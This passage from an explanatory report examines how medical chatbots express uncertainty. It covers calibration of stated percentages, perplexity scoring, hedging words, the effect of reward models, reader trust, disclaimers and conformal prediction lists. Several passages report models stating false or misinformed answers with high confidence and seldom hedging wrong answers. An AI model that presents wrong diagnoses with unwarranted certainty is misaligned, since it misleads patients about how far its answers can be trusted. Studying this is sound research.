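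The results for o1-mini are more encouraging, since it lost only 2.1 points with biased patients. But it was also the most accurate model to begin with, so its resistance may reflect better medical knowledge as much as longer reasoning. In the test of emergency cases, GPT-5.2 used extended reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 did not, which fits the idea that reasoning helps, but the two models differ in many other ways. ChatGPT Health ran on a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini, and comments still affected its recommendations.

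The evidence on the order of findings is the most relevant to current chatbots because *CLIMB* tested recent models, although GPT-5.6 already has successors. The evidence on patients' guesses is older. Zuo and colleagues measured large falls in accuracy in models that companies replaced long ago, and the ChatGPT Health results describe the product in January 2026. A better test would give a current model the same patients with reasoning on and off, and would include some patients who guess correctly.

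## Attaching a likelihood to each diagnosis

In the opening example, the doctor could act because the chance of a haemorrhage was expressed as a number, 5% before the patient answered and 32% afterwards. A chatbot usually lists diagnoses in order but without numbers. It will normally give percentages if asked, but their usefulness depends on where they come from and how well they match what happens to patients.

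### Where a likelihood could come from

One source of these likelihoods is the probabilities an LLM uses to choose each token, which is a word or part of a word. A researcher can ask whether a patient has sepsis, offer the answers A for yes and B for no, and compare the probabilities of the two letters. Companies often hide these probabilities from users.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If a model names migraine in 14 of 20 replies, the method gives migraine a confidence of 70%. This works with any chatbot, but it takes much more computation than a single reply. It also measures only consistency, so a model that has learned something false can give the same wrong diagnosis in all 20 replies and receive a confidence of 100%.

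The simplest method is to ask the model to give the likelihood of each diagnosis as a number or a phrase. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities are not interchangeable, because either can match the model's accuracy when the other does not. Patients normally see only the stated confidence.

Most research measures a model's confidence in the one answer it has chosen, but a differential needs a probability for every condition on the list, including the unlikely ones.

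### What calibration measures

Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot gives each of 100 patients a diagnosis and says it is 80% sure. If 80 of the diagnoses are right, the chatbot is well calibrated at that level, even though 20 patients got a wrong answer. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups with similar stated confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

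*ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)*

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. The outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

*Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²*

Lower values are better for both. A third measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

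In this invented example, three models each diagnose 100 patients and get 70 right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for everyone | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for everyone | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 60 patients (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The model that reports 70% confidence for every patient has a perfect ECE, but its confidence gives patients no reason to trust one diagnosis more than another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence. Only the third model would help someone decide whether to get a second opinion.

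### Stated confidence on medical questions

The best recent results come from exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. Each model answered, then rated its answer from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but had an ECE of 0.094 because it was overconfident.

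An average gap of 6 percentage points does not by itself justify printing a model's likelihoods. The models answered 85–91% of the questions correctly, so a model could do well on this measure by giving a likelihood of 90% every time. The ECE also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues interpret an ECE of 0.10 as confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten. That does not follow, because a model whose stated confidence is too low can also have an ECE of 0.10.

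*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a study by Xiong and colleagues in which the confidence that language models stated mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduced the calibration error, which is promising for differential diagnosis. However, as the influenza example showed, probabilities that add up to 100% do not suit patients who have two conditions at once.

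Calibration may also fail where a differential matters most. The medical model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was mostly underconfident, averaging 75–85% confidence in conditions where it was always right. The exception was a set of cases with competing signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, where it got four of nine answers right but still averaged 73% confidence. Nine answers are too few to establish a pattern.

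Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, put simulated patients' questions about radiology reports to three older models, which rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 10. Among answers containing clinically significant misinformation, the share rated 8 or higher was 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 94% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok. A patient who trusted every answer rated 8 or higher would have accepted most of this misinformation, though these figures do not show whether correct answers were rated higher still.

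### Estimating the probability of a disease

Confidence in an exam answer differs from the probability that a patient has a disease. Gao and colleagues tested estimates of that probability on the records of 660 patients at a large US hospital. Doctors had reviewed the charts and found sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%.

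The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and blood results into text, which they gave to two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B. They then obtained probabilities in three ways:

- They compared the probabilities of the letters A and B as answers to a yes-or-no question.
- They asked how likely the disease was and used the percentage the model stated.
- They took the numbers that represent the text inside the model and trained a conventional classifier on them.

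For comparison, they trained the same type of classifier directly on the patients' data. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for Llama and for this classifier.

| Method | Sepsis | Irregular heartbeat | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on patient data | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Letter probabilities | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Stated percentage | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Classifier on the model's internal numbers | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

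The letter probabilities and the stated percentages separated patients with a disease from those without it about as well as chance, with average AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51. The letter method gave every patient a probability between 32.3% and 33.7%, whichever disease the question was about. Its low ECE for sepsis therefore reflects little more than how common sepsis was in this group.

The stated percentages were also unstable. An ECE of 0.77 for heart failure implies that Llama gave patients an average probability of almost 90%, when only 11% had the disease. The ECE fell to 0.01 when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description. An ECE that low is normally excellent, but a model could achieve it by giving every patient a probability of about 11%.

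Both models are old, and newer ones may do much better. The models also had no examples to learn from, whereas the classifiers were trained on patients from the same hospital. Gao and colleagues accept that this training makes the third method's good results unsurprising. Still, those results suggest that the models' internal numbers retained useful information missing from their answers.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports similar evidence from forecasting. A small program that read a model's internal state had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% came true only 70% of the time.

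Stated percentages can also work reasonably well. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested an LLM on patients who had already had a haemorrhage and might later lose blood supply to part of the brain. Its percentages rose roughly in line with the actual risk, and its Brier scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.189. The reported results imply that about 30% of the patients developed the complication, so giving everyone a 30% probability would have scored 0.21. The model did somewhat better, but it had to predict only one complication of a known disease.

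Developers can correct poor percentages by recalibrating them. If diagnoses that a model rates at 90% are correct only 70% of the time, the software can show 70% instead. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* found that raw LLM probabilities for sepsis, stomach cancer and leukaemia clustered near 0 and 1. After recalibration, their Brier scores were comparable to those of the best conventional methods. However, recalibration requires knowing the outcomes of similar patients, and a chatbot company may never learn what its users actually had.

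### Scoring each diagnosis by how predictable it is

Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, returned to token probabilities but used them to score whole lists. Perplexity measures how surprising a piece of text is to a model:

*perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens in the diagnosis, given the case)*

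If every token in a diagnosis has a probability of 1 in 40, the diagnosis has a perplexity of 40. A lower perplexity means the diagnosis is easier to predict from the case.

The researchers used 392 published case reports, cut off before the diagnosis. For each case, they had lists of up to ten possible diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA 2 had generated in 2023. They gave a separate small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, each case followed by the words "The final diagnosis is", and used it to score every diagnosis on that case's lists.

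Correct diagnoses scored better, with a median perplexity of 43 compared with 133 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.67. When a list contained the correct diagnosis, it scored better than the average of the wrong ones about 90% of the time. This is a low bar, because a few far-fetched suggestions can push the average into the hundreds or thousands. The correct diagnosis scored better than every wrong one in only about a quarter of the lists.

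The models' own order was much better than sorting by perplexity. GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 214 of the 340 lists that contained it (63%), while sorting by perplexity would have put it first in only 82 (24%). The order in which a model lists its diagnoses can therefore be useful even when a score from token probabilities is not.

Perplexity depends on a diagnosis's wording as well as its medical plausibility. In one case, the vague answer "infection" scored 31, not far behind the correct "immune checkpoint inhibitor-associated pneumonitis" at 19. The scoring model may also have seen some of the case reports in training. But some of the diagnoses counted as wrong probably belonged on the list, which would make the method look worse than it is. A larger model or one with medical training might also score the lists better.

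### Whether "likely" and "possibly" mean different things

A chatbot can avoid numbers by using words, but these are informative only if they reflect how confident the model is. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a way to measure this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*:

*faithfulness = 1 − average gap between how decisive the wording is and how confident the model is*

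The confidence estimate came from the agreement between 20 repeated answers, and another model judged how decisive the wording was. If a chatbot says "This is a migraine" (decisiveness 1) but names migraine in 12 of 20 replies (confidence 0.6), the answer scores 0.6. The overall score weights each level of confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged.

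Faithful wording is not necessarily accurate. A model that gives the same wrong diagnosis 20 times and states it firmly is perfectly faithful.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Simple instructions raised them to between 0.50 and 0.62. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time.

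These scores are based on the assumption that models use words as people do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) drops that assumption. If a model consistently used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a reader could learn to interpret the word that way. Liu and Cohan calculated the average confidence behind each phrase for 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

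The meanings of the phrases changed from one task to another. GPT-5's average confidence when it used a phrase predicted its confidence in new answers to within 11 percentage points on the same set of questions, but only to within 26 points on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with an error of 12 points on a different set, but its average confidence was nearly the same for every phrase.

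Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but largely because the rankings included unhedged statements as a separate category. Without them, the average correlation between the rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Readers can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but often very little from whether it says "likely" or "possibly". A prompt like those in *MetaFaith* made the phrases even harder to distinguish. The questions were not specifically about diagnosis, so a model might use these words more consistently when diagnosing, but that can't be assumed.

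Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedging words with the other sources of confidence. They trained a small program on people's ratings to convert hedges into numbers. The table shows the ECE on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, excluding questions a model declined to answer.

| Model | Words, ordinary prompt | Words, told to hedge | Stated number | Repeated answers |
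|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The errors are much larger than on the medical exam, partly because these questions are very hard. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge made its words far better calibrated than its numbers, but the same instruction did almost nothing for GPT-5. Developers who want to show uncertainty therefore have to test each model.

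### Three faults behind a confident wrong answer

Suppose a chatbot tells the patient with the sudden headache that they have a migraine, and says nothing else. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, offer a framework that separates the possible faults. They apply it to premature closure, and the headache example would look like this:

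| Fault | In the headache example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong confidence in a diagnosis (semantic miscalibration) | It is 95% sure of migraine when the true figure is 57% | Compare confidence with how often the diagnosis is right |
| Wrong decision to answer (metacognitive miscalibration) | It does not ask how quickly the pain came on | See whether it answers, asks or refers when facts are missing |
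| Neglect of less common candidates (distributional miscalibration) | It leaves out haemorrhage because migraine is more common | Compare its lists with the range of plausible conditions |

These faults can occur separately. As Hu and colleagues point out, a model may have low confidence in a diagnosis and still give it, because its training favours answering. More accurate percentages would not fix that. For example, a chatbot could correctly tell a patient that migraine is 80% likely when it would be more useful to ask how quickly the pain came on.

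Hu and colleagues use the framework to argue for more testing and report no new experiments. They acknowledge that it describes failures without establishing their causes, so one remedy may not fix all three. The framework also doesn't specify what a good list should match. A model that mentioned conditions only as often as they occur would leave out haemorrhage, which doctors must not miss, for most patients with headaches.

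Extra training can help models recognise diagnostic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested this ability on hospital records. The best standard model was 5.7% accurate, while models with extra training for the task reached 59–66%.

### Whether a chatbot should print percentages

The argument for giving percentages is that decisions depend on how likely each condition is. A patient with a 32% chance of a haemorrhage needs a scan, but "possibly a haemorrhage" could mean 32% or 1%. Words like "possibly" are not a safe substitute if the model uses them inconsistently.

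But must-not-miss conditions require more precise probabilities than any of these studies has demonstrated. In the earlier example of a test threshold, doctors would investigate a condition with a probability above about 3%. If a chatbot estimates 1% when the true figure is 5%, it wrongly puts the patient below that threshold, even though its error of 4 percentage points is smaller than the best model's average gap on the medical exam.

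Users also cannot look up how reliable the percentages are. Hu and colleagues checked the reports released with major models and found no calibration measures in any since GPT-4's, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Even a published average could hide large differences between specialties, as the exam results did.

On present evidence, a general chatbot should not give a percentage for each diagnosis. A tool for one complaint, such as headache, could reasonably do so if its developers had checked the figures against outcomes in patients like its users, and repeated the check whenever the model changed. Until then, a chatbot can still name the most likely diagnosis and any dangerous condition that must not be missed, as a good doctor would. Patients would be little worse off than at an ordinary appointment, because doctors also misjudge these probabilities and seldom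 calculate them.

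## Hedged wording: why models use little of it and what readers make of it

A chatbot that gives no percentages can still express doubt in words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites Fraser's description of hedges as expressions that show how far a speaker is committed to the truth of a statement. In reply to the patient with the sudden headache, a chatbot could use:

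- a first-person hedge: "I'm not sure, but it may be a migraine"
- an impersonal hedge: "It is unclear, but it may be a migraine"
- a general disclaimer: "AI can make mistakes"

The two hedges apply to this particular diagnosis, but the disclaimer appears under every answer. It therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot help the patient tell a right answer from a wrong one. A hedge can help only if the chatbot uses it more often when its answer is wrong.

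### How often models hedge without being asked

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine 2023 models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, no more than 5% of the answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, about 65% did, but most models expressed confidence more often than doubt. Confident-sounding answers were right only 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, so even in these early models a hedge was some indication that the answer was less likely to be right.

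Companies have since replaced all nine models. The five newer models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged more than these did, but still infrequently. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so the likelihood ratio for error is about 2.2 for a hedged answer and about 0.85 for an unhedged one. About 44% of all the answers were wrong, including 64% of the hedged ones. The absence of a hedge offers little reassurance, since 40% of the unhedged answers were also wrong.

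Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers did not count "likely" as a hedge and the prompt told the models to answer concisely. But when a question left out its subject and a model answered anyway, the model mentioned the missing context or the subject it had assumed only 5.7% of the time. A medical equivalent would be diagnosing a migraine without adding "assuming the pain came on gradually".

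Chatbots may give frightened patients even less information about likelihood. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study by Jackson and colleagues in which LLMs explained probabilities less often when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious.

### Why training discourages doubt

Part of the reason chatbots hedge little seems to be that companies train them on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each answer. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the chatbot learns to avoid hedging.

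Zhou and colleagues found signs of this at each stage. Models without this training expressed doubt more often than confidence, while models with it did the opposite. A public reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human preference data used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. People also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones.

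The difference in the human data is small and does not prove that people dislike hedging. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so people may have rejected some of them because they were wrong.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided that problem by giving reward models the same answer with and without a hedge. They argue that a good reward model should rank answers in this order:

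*correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct*

Researchers tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues used and four much newer ones. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. A reward model may therefore score a confident wrong diagnosis above a hedged correct one.

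The researchers reduced this bias by finding the direction in each reward model's internal numbers that corresponded to hedging and removing it. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so we don't know how much more such a chatbot would hedge, or whether it would hedge in the right places.

Preference training is probably not the only reason models hedge so little. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also looks for biases in the text and example conversations from earlier training. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) conjecture that after a model writes an answer, it writes the explanation that best fits that answer, which tends to sound assertive. They did not test this.

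### How people treat an answer without a hedge

People tend to read a plain answer as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer. They chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time when the opening sounded certain, and about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

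In a longer version, three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on the AI. For the first group, the AI hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its correct ones, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. The second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and made the right choice only 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though the hedges were reliable again. The third group saw five correct answers with unnecessary hedges and later recovered to 98%.

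False confidence therefore had a more lasting effect than unnecessary doubt. The groups were small, the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, and the questions were about trivia such as capital cities, not health. But patients rarely find out within seconds whether a chatbot was right, so the effect of false confidence could last even longer for them.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

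Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They put eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions to 404 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", with links to sources. The answers were lightly edited replies that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023, and half were wrong.

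One group saw AI answers without hedges. In the second group, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, a random half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI answers. The table shows estimated averages, with confidence and willingness to use the system rated from 1 to 5.

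| | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Searched the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own answer | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Willingness to use the system | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

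The people without AI agreed with its answers 58.4% of the time without seeing them, which gives a baseline for how often the others might have agreed by chance or from their own research. They were also the most accurate group, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement, confidence in the AI and willingness to use it, and significantly raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters, but their evidence is weaker than these results suggest. When they compared the two kinds of hedge directly, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. Agreement also fell more in the impersonal group, from 84.7% of unhedged answers to 70.9% of hedged ones, than in the first-person group, where it fell from 79.5%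 to 73.4%.

A hedge also led some people to check the answer. In the first-person group, participants searched the internet after 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. Most people did not search after reading "I'm not sure". Many said they had used the linked sources, but participants clicked on links for only about a third of the questions, and some may have read just the titles.

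People also explained the doubt differently depending on the hedge. With first-person hedges, 20.7% mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% with impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. An impersonal hedge could therefore mislead the patient with the headache, who might take "it is unclear" to mean that nobody could tell, when a doctor could find out with a scan.

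These participants were paid to answer set questions. Someone worried about their own symptoms might check more carefully, or might hold on to the answer they hoped for.

### The gap between a model's confidence and the reader's

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers can judge an answer from its wording. They showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to multiple-choice or trivia questions, and asked them how likely each answer was to be correct. They then compared these judgements with the models' confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

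| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the ordinary explanations could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors, which is a concern when chatbots answer health questions at length.

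The researchers then had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and readers' confidence rose with each step. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, they kept only the judgements where it did. In that subset, readers' confidence better matched how often the answers were right, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the earlier studies of hedging phrases found that it is hard to match the wording to the model's confidence.

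When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could look for other information, which probably explains why hedges improved their accuracy.

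More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions adapted from the collection that Kim and colleagues used. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

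Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays did not change agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. The scores for each step also made them check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. These results do not contradict those for hedges, because the uncertainty scores came from the model, which was often overconfident when wrong, so a low uncertainty score may have made a wrong answer look safer.

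### Disclaimers and longer warnings

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more informative warnings do better than the usual disclaimer. They randomly divided 500 US adults into five groups. One group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 people first read a series of cards about the risks of AI, each with an example of a poor reply to a health question. The cards described either general or health-specific risks, and some sets also explained how LLMs produce such errors.

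Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations with ChatGPT replies and rated their trust in AI for health information from 1 to 5. People who had read the cards averaged 2.73, compared with 3.13 for those who had seen only the disclaimer. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no significant further effect.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to use an LLM for health questions. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants wrote that they would be careful or verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One participant wrote that the unreliability "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it".

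The effects also depended on how much people already knew about LLMs. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, the people who knew least trusted LLMs most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew least, and only people who knew more became more confident about when to rely on LLMs. These results come from exploratory tests, and the measure of knowledge had only two questions.

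Every group saw the disclaimer or something stronger, so the experiment cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself. It also did not test whether people made better decisions. A person could become less confident because they had realised how hard it is to judge a chatbot's answer, which would be an improvement. People who have just read several cards about the dangers of AI may also report less trust partly because they think the researchers expect it.

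### When lower trust helps

People were less willing to use the AI after first-person hedges, much as parents in the experiment by Bhise and colleagues trusted a doctor less after "not sure" than after a list of possible conditions. But the AI still gave an answer when it hedged, unlike the doctor who said "not sure". The story given to the parents also had no right or wrong diagnosis, so the experiment could not show whether the loss of trust was deserved. Kim and colleagues used medical questions with known answers, so they could separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

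| | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, group with no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A hedge made people more likely to reject the AI's answer, which helped them when the answer was wrong and hurt them when it was right. The first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on wrong answers and lowered it by 3.0 points on right ones. If a chatbot hedged everything, the overall effect would be:

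*change in accuracy = (share of answers wrong × 8.4) − (share right × 3.0)*

This is a gain of 2.7 points if the AI is right half the time, but a loss of 1.9 points if it is right 90% of the time. The break-even accuracy is about 74%, or 57% with the impersonal hedge. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, so they illustrate the trade-off but are a less reliable guide to its size.

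A more accurate chatbot therefore has to be more selective about when it hedges. On the same figures, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would have to hedge its wrong answers at least 3.2 times as often as its right ones for hedging to do more good than harm. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged their wrong answers only about 2.2 times as often as their right ones.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in medicine they are not. If "I'm not sure, but it may be a migraine" makes the patient with the sudden headache go for a scan, the hedge could save their life if the diagnosis is wrong, and leads to an unnecessary trip if it is right. Hedging the advice, as in "I'm not sure, but you may need to go to hospital", could have the opposite effect, by giving a patient with a haemorrhage a reason to stay at home. A chatbot that is unsure of the diagnosis can still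 tell the patient clearly what to do next.

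## Ranked lists: what readers do with several options

A patient who reads "I'm not sure, but it may be a migraine" learns that the answer is uncertain, but not what else could be causing the headache. A ranked answer, such as "most likely a migraine, less likely bleeding around the brain or meningitis", names the alternatives and ranks them by likelihood. Steyvers and colleagues found that people could tell when an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. A list at least gives them some candidates.

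If the length of a list varies, it can also indicate the system's confidence, with one entry suggesting fairly high confidence and six suggesting less. A fixed length doesn't provide this information. AMIE, for example, listed ten diagnoses for every case, however easy.

### How to make the length reflect the doubt

A prediction set is a list of candidates sized so that it contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a way of building these sets from the output of almost any model. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard method. With invented numbers, developers of a headache tool could apply it like this:

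1. They collect 19 past patients whose diagnoses they know and whose records the model has not learned from.
2. For each patient, they take the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. If the model gave migraine 80% and the patient had a migraine, the score is 0.20. A high score means the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick a cut-off. For a rate of 90%, they multiply 20 (the number of patients plus one) by 0.9 and take the 18th score. Suppose it is 0.80.
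4. For a new patient, the tool lists every condition that would score 0.80 or less, which means every condition with a probability of at least 20%.

The method works because the score of a new patient who resembles the 19 past ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of landing in the first 18. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, which makes the method attractive for chatbots. But if the probabilities contain little information about the patient, the lists have to be long to reach 90%.

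In the worked example at the start, migraine had a probability of 80% and haemorrhage 5% before the patient described the onset of the pain, so the tool would list only migraine. After the description, the probabilities were 57% and 32%, so it would list both.

The first of these lists leaves out a must-not-miss condition, and a higher rate may not fix this. For 95%, the developers would take the 19th score. If that were 0.93, the tool would list every condition with a probability of at least 7% and still leave out haemorrhage. If 5% of headache patients have a haemorrhage, a tool could meet the guarantee without ever listing it, by including the right diagnosis for the other 95%.

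Hullman, Wu and colleagues warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that researchers occasionally misread the chosen rate as applying to an individual patient's list. The rate is an average over many patients, and it can be much lower for some kinds of patient than for others. Variants of the method guarantee the rate separately for chosen groups, but they need more data. The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling past ones, so a tool set up using data from emergency patients might not achieve its stated rate among people at home.

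### Lists of fixed and varying length

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether people benefit from such lists. They recruited 450 people online for three tasks, none of them medical. Participants had to identify an everyday object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw three suggestions from a model, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set.

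The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance that the list contains the answer | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Average length of the varying list | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Participants chose from the fixed list | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Participants chose from the varying list | 95% | 92% | 99% |
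| Model's first choice was correct | 83% | 67% | 91% |

People with varying lists were significantly more accurate than people with fixed lists in all three tasks. Fixed lists were significantly better than no help in only two of the tasks. Neither kind of list consistently made people faster.

The lists that varied in length were shorter on average, and their length also indicated how hard the question was. The experiment cannot fully separate these two advantages, but people gained most when the list had a single entry. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with slightly longer lists, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about as well as before with lists of any given length, but they saw fewer lists with one entry.

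That is less encouraging for medicine, because the researchers balanced the tasks so that every answer was equally common and no mistake was worse than another. A list that contains only "migraine" is the easiest to use, but it could lead a patient with a haemorrhage to go to bed instead of seeking care.

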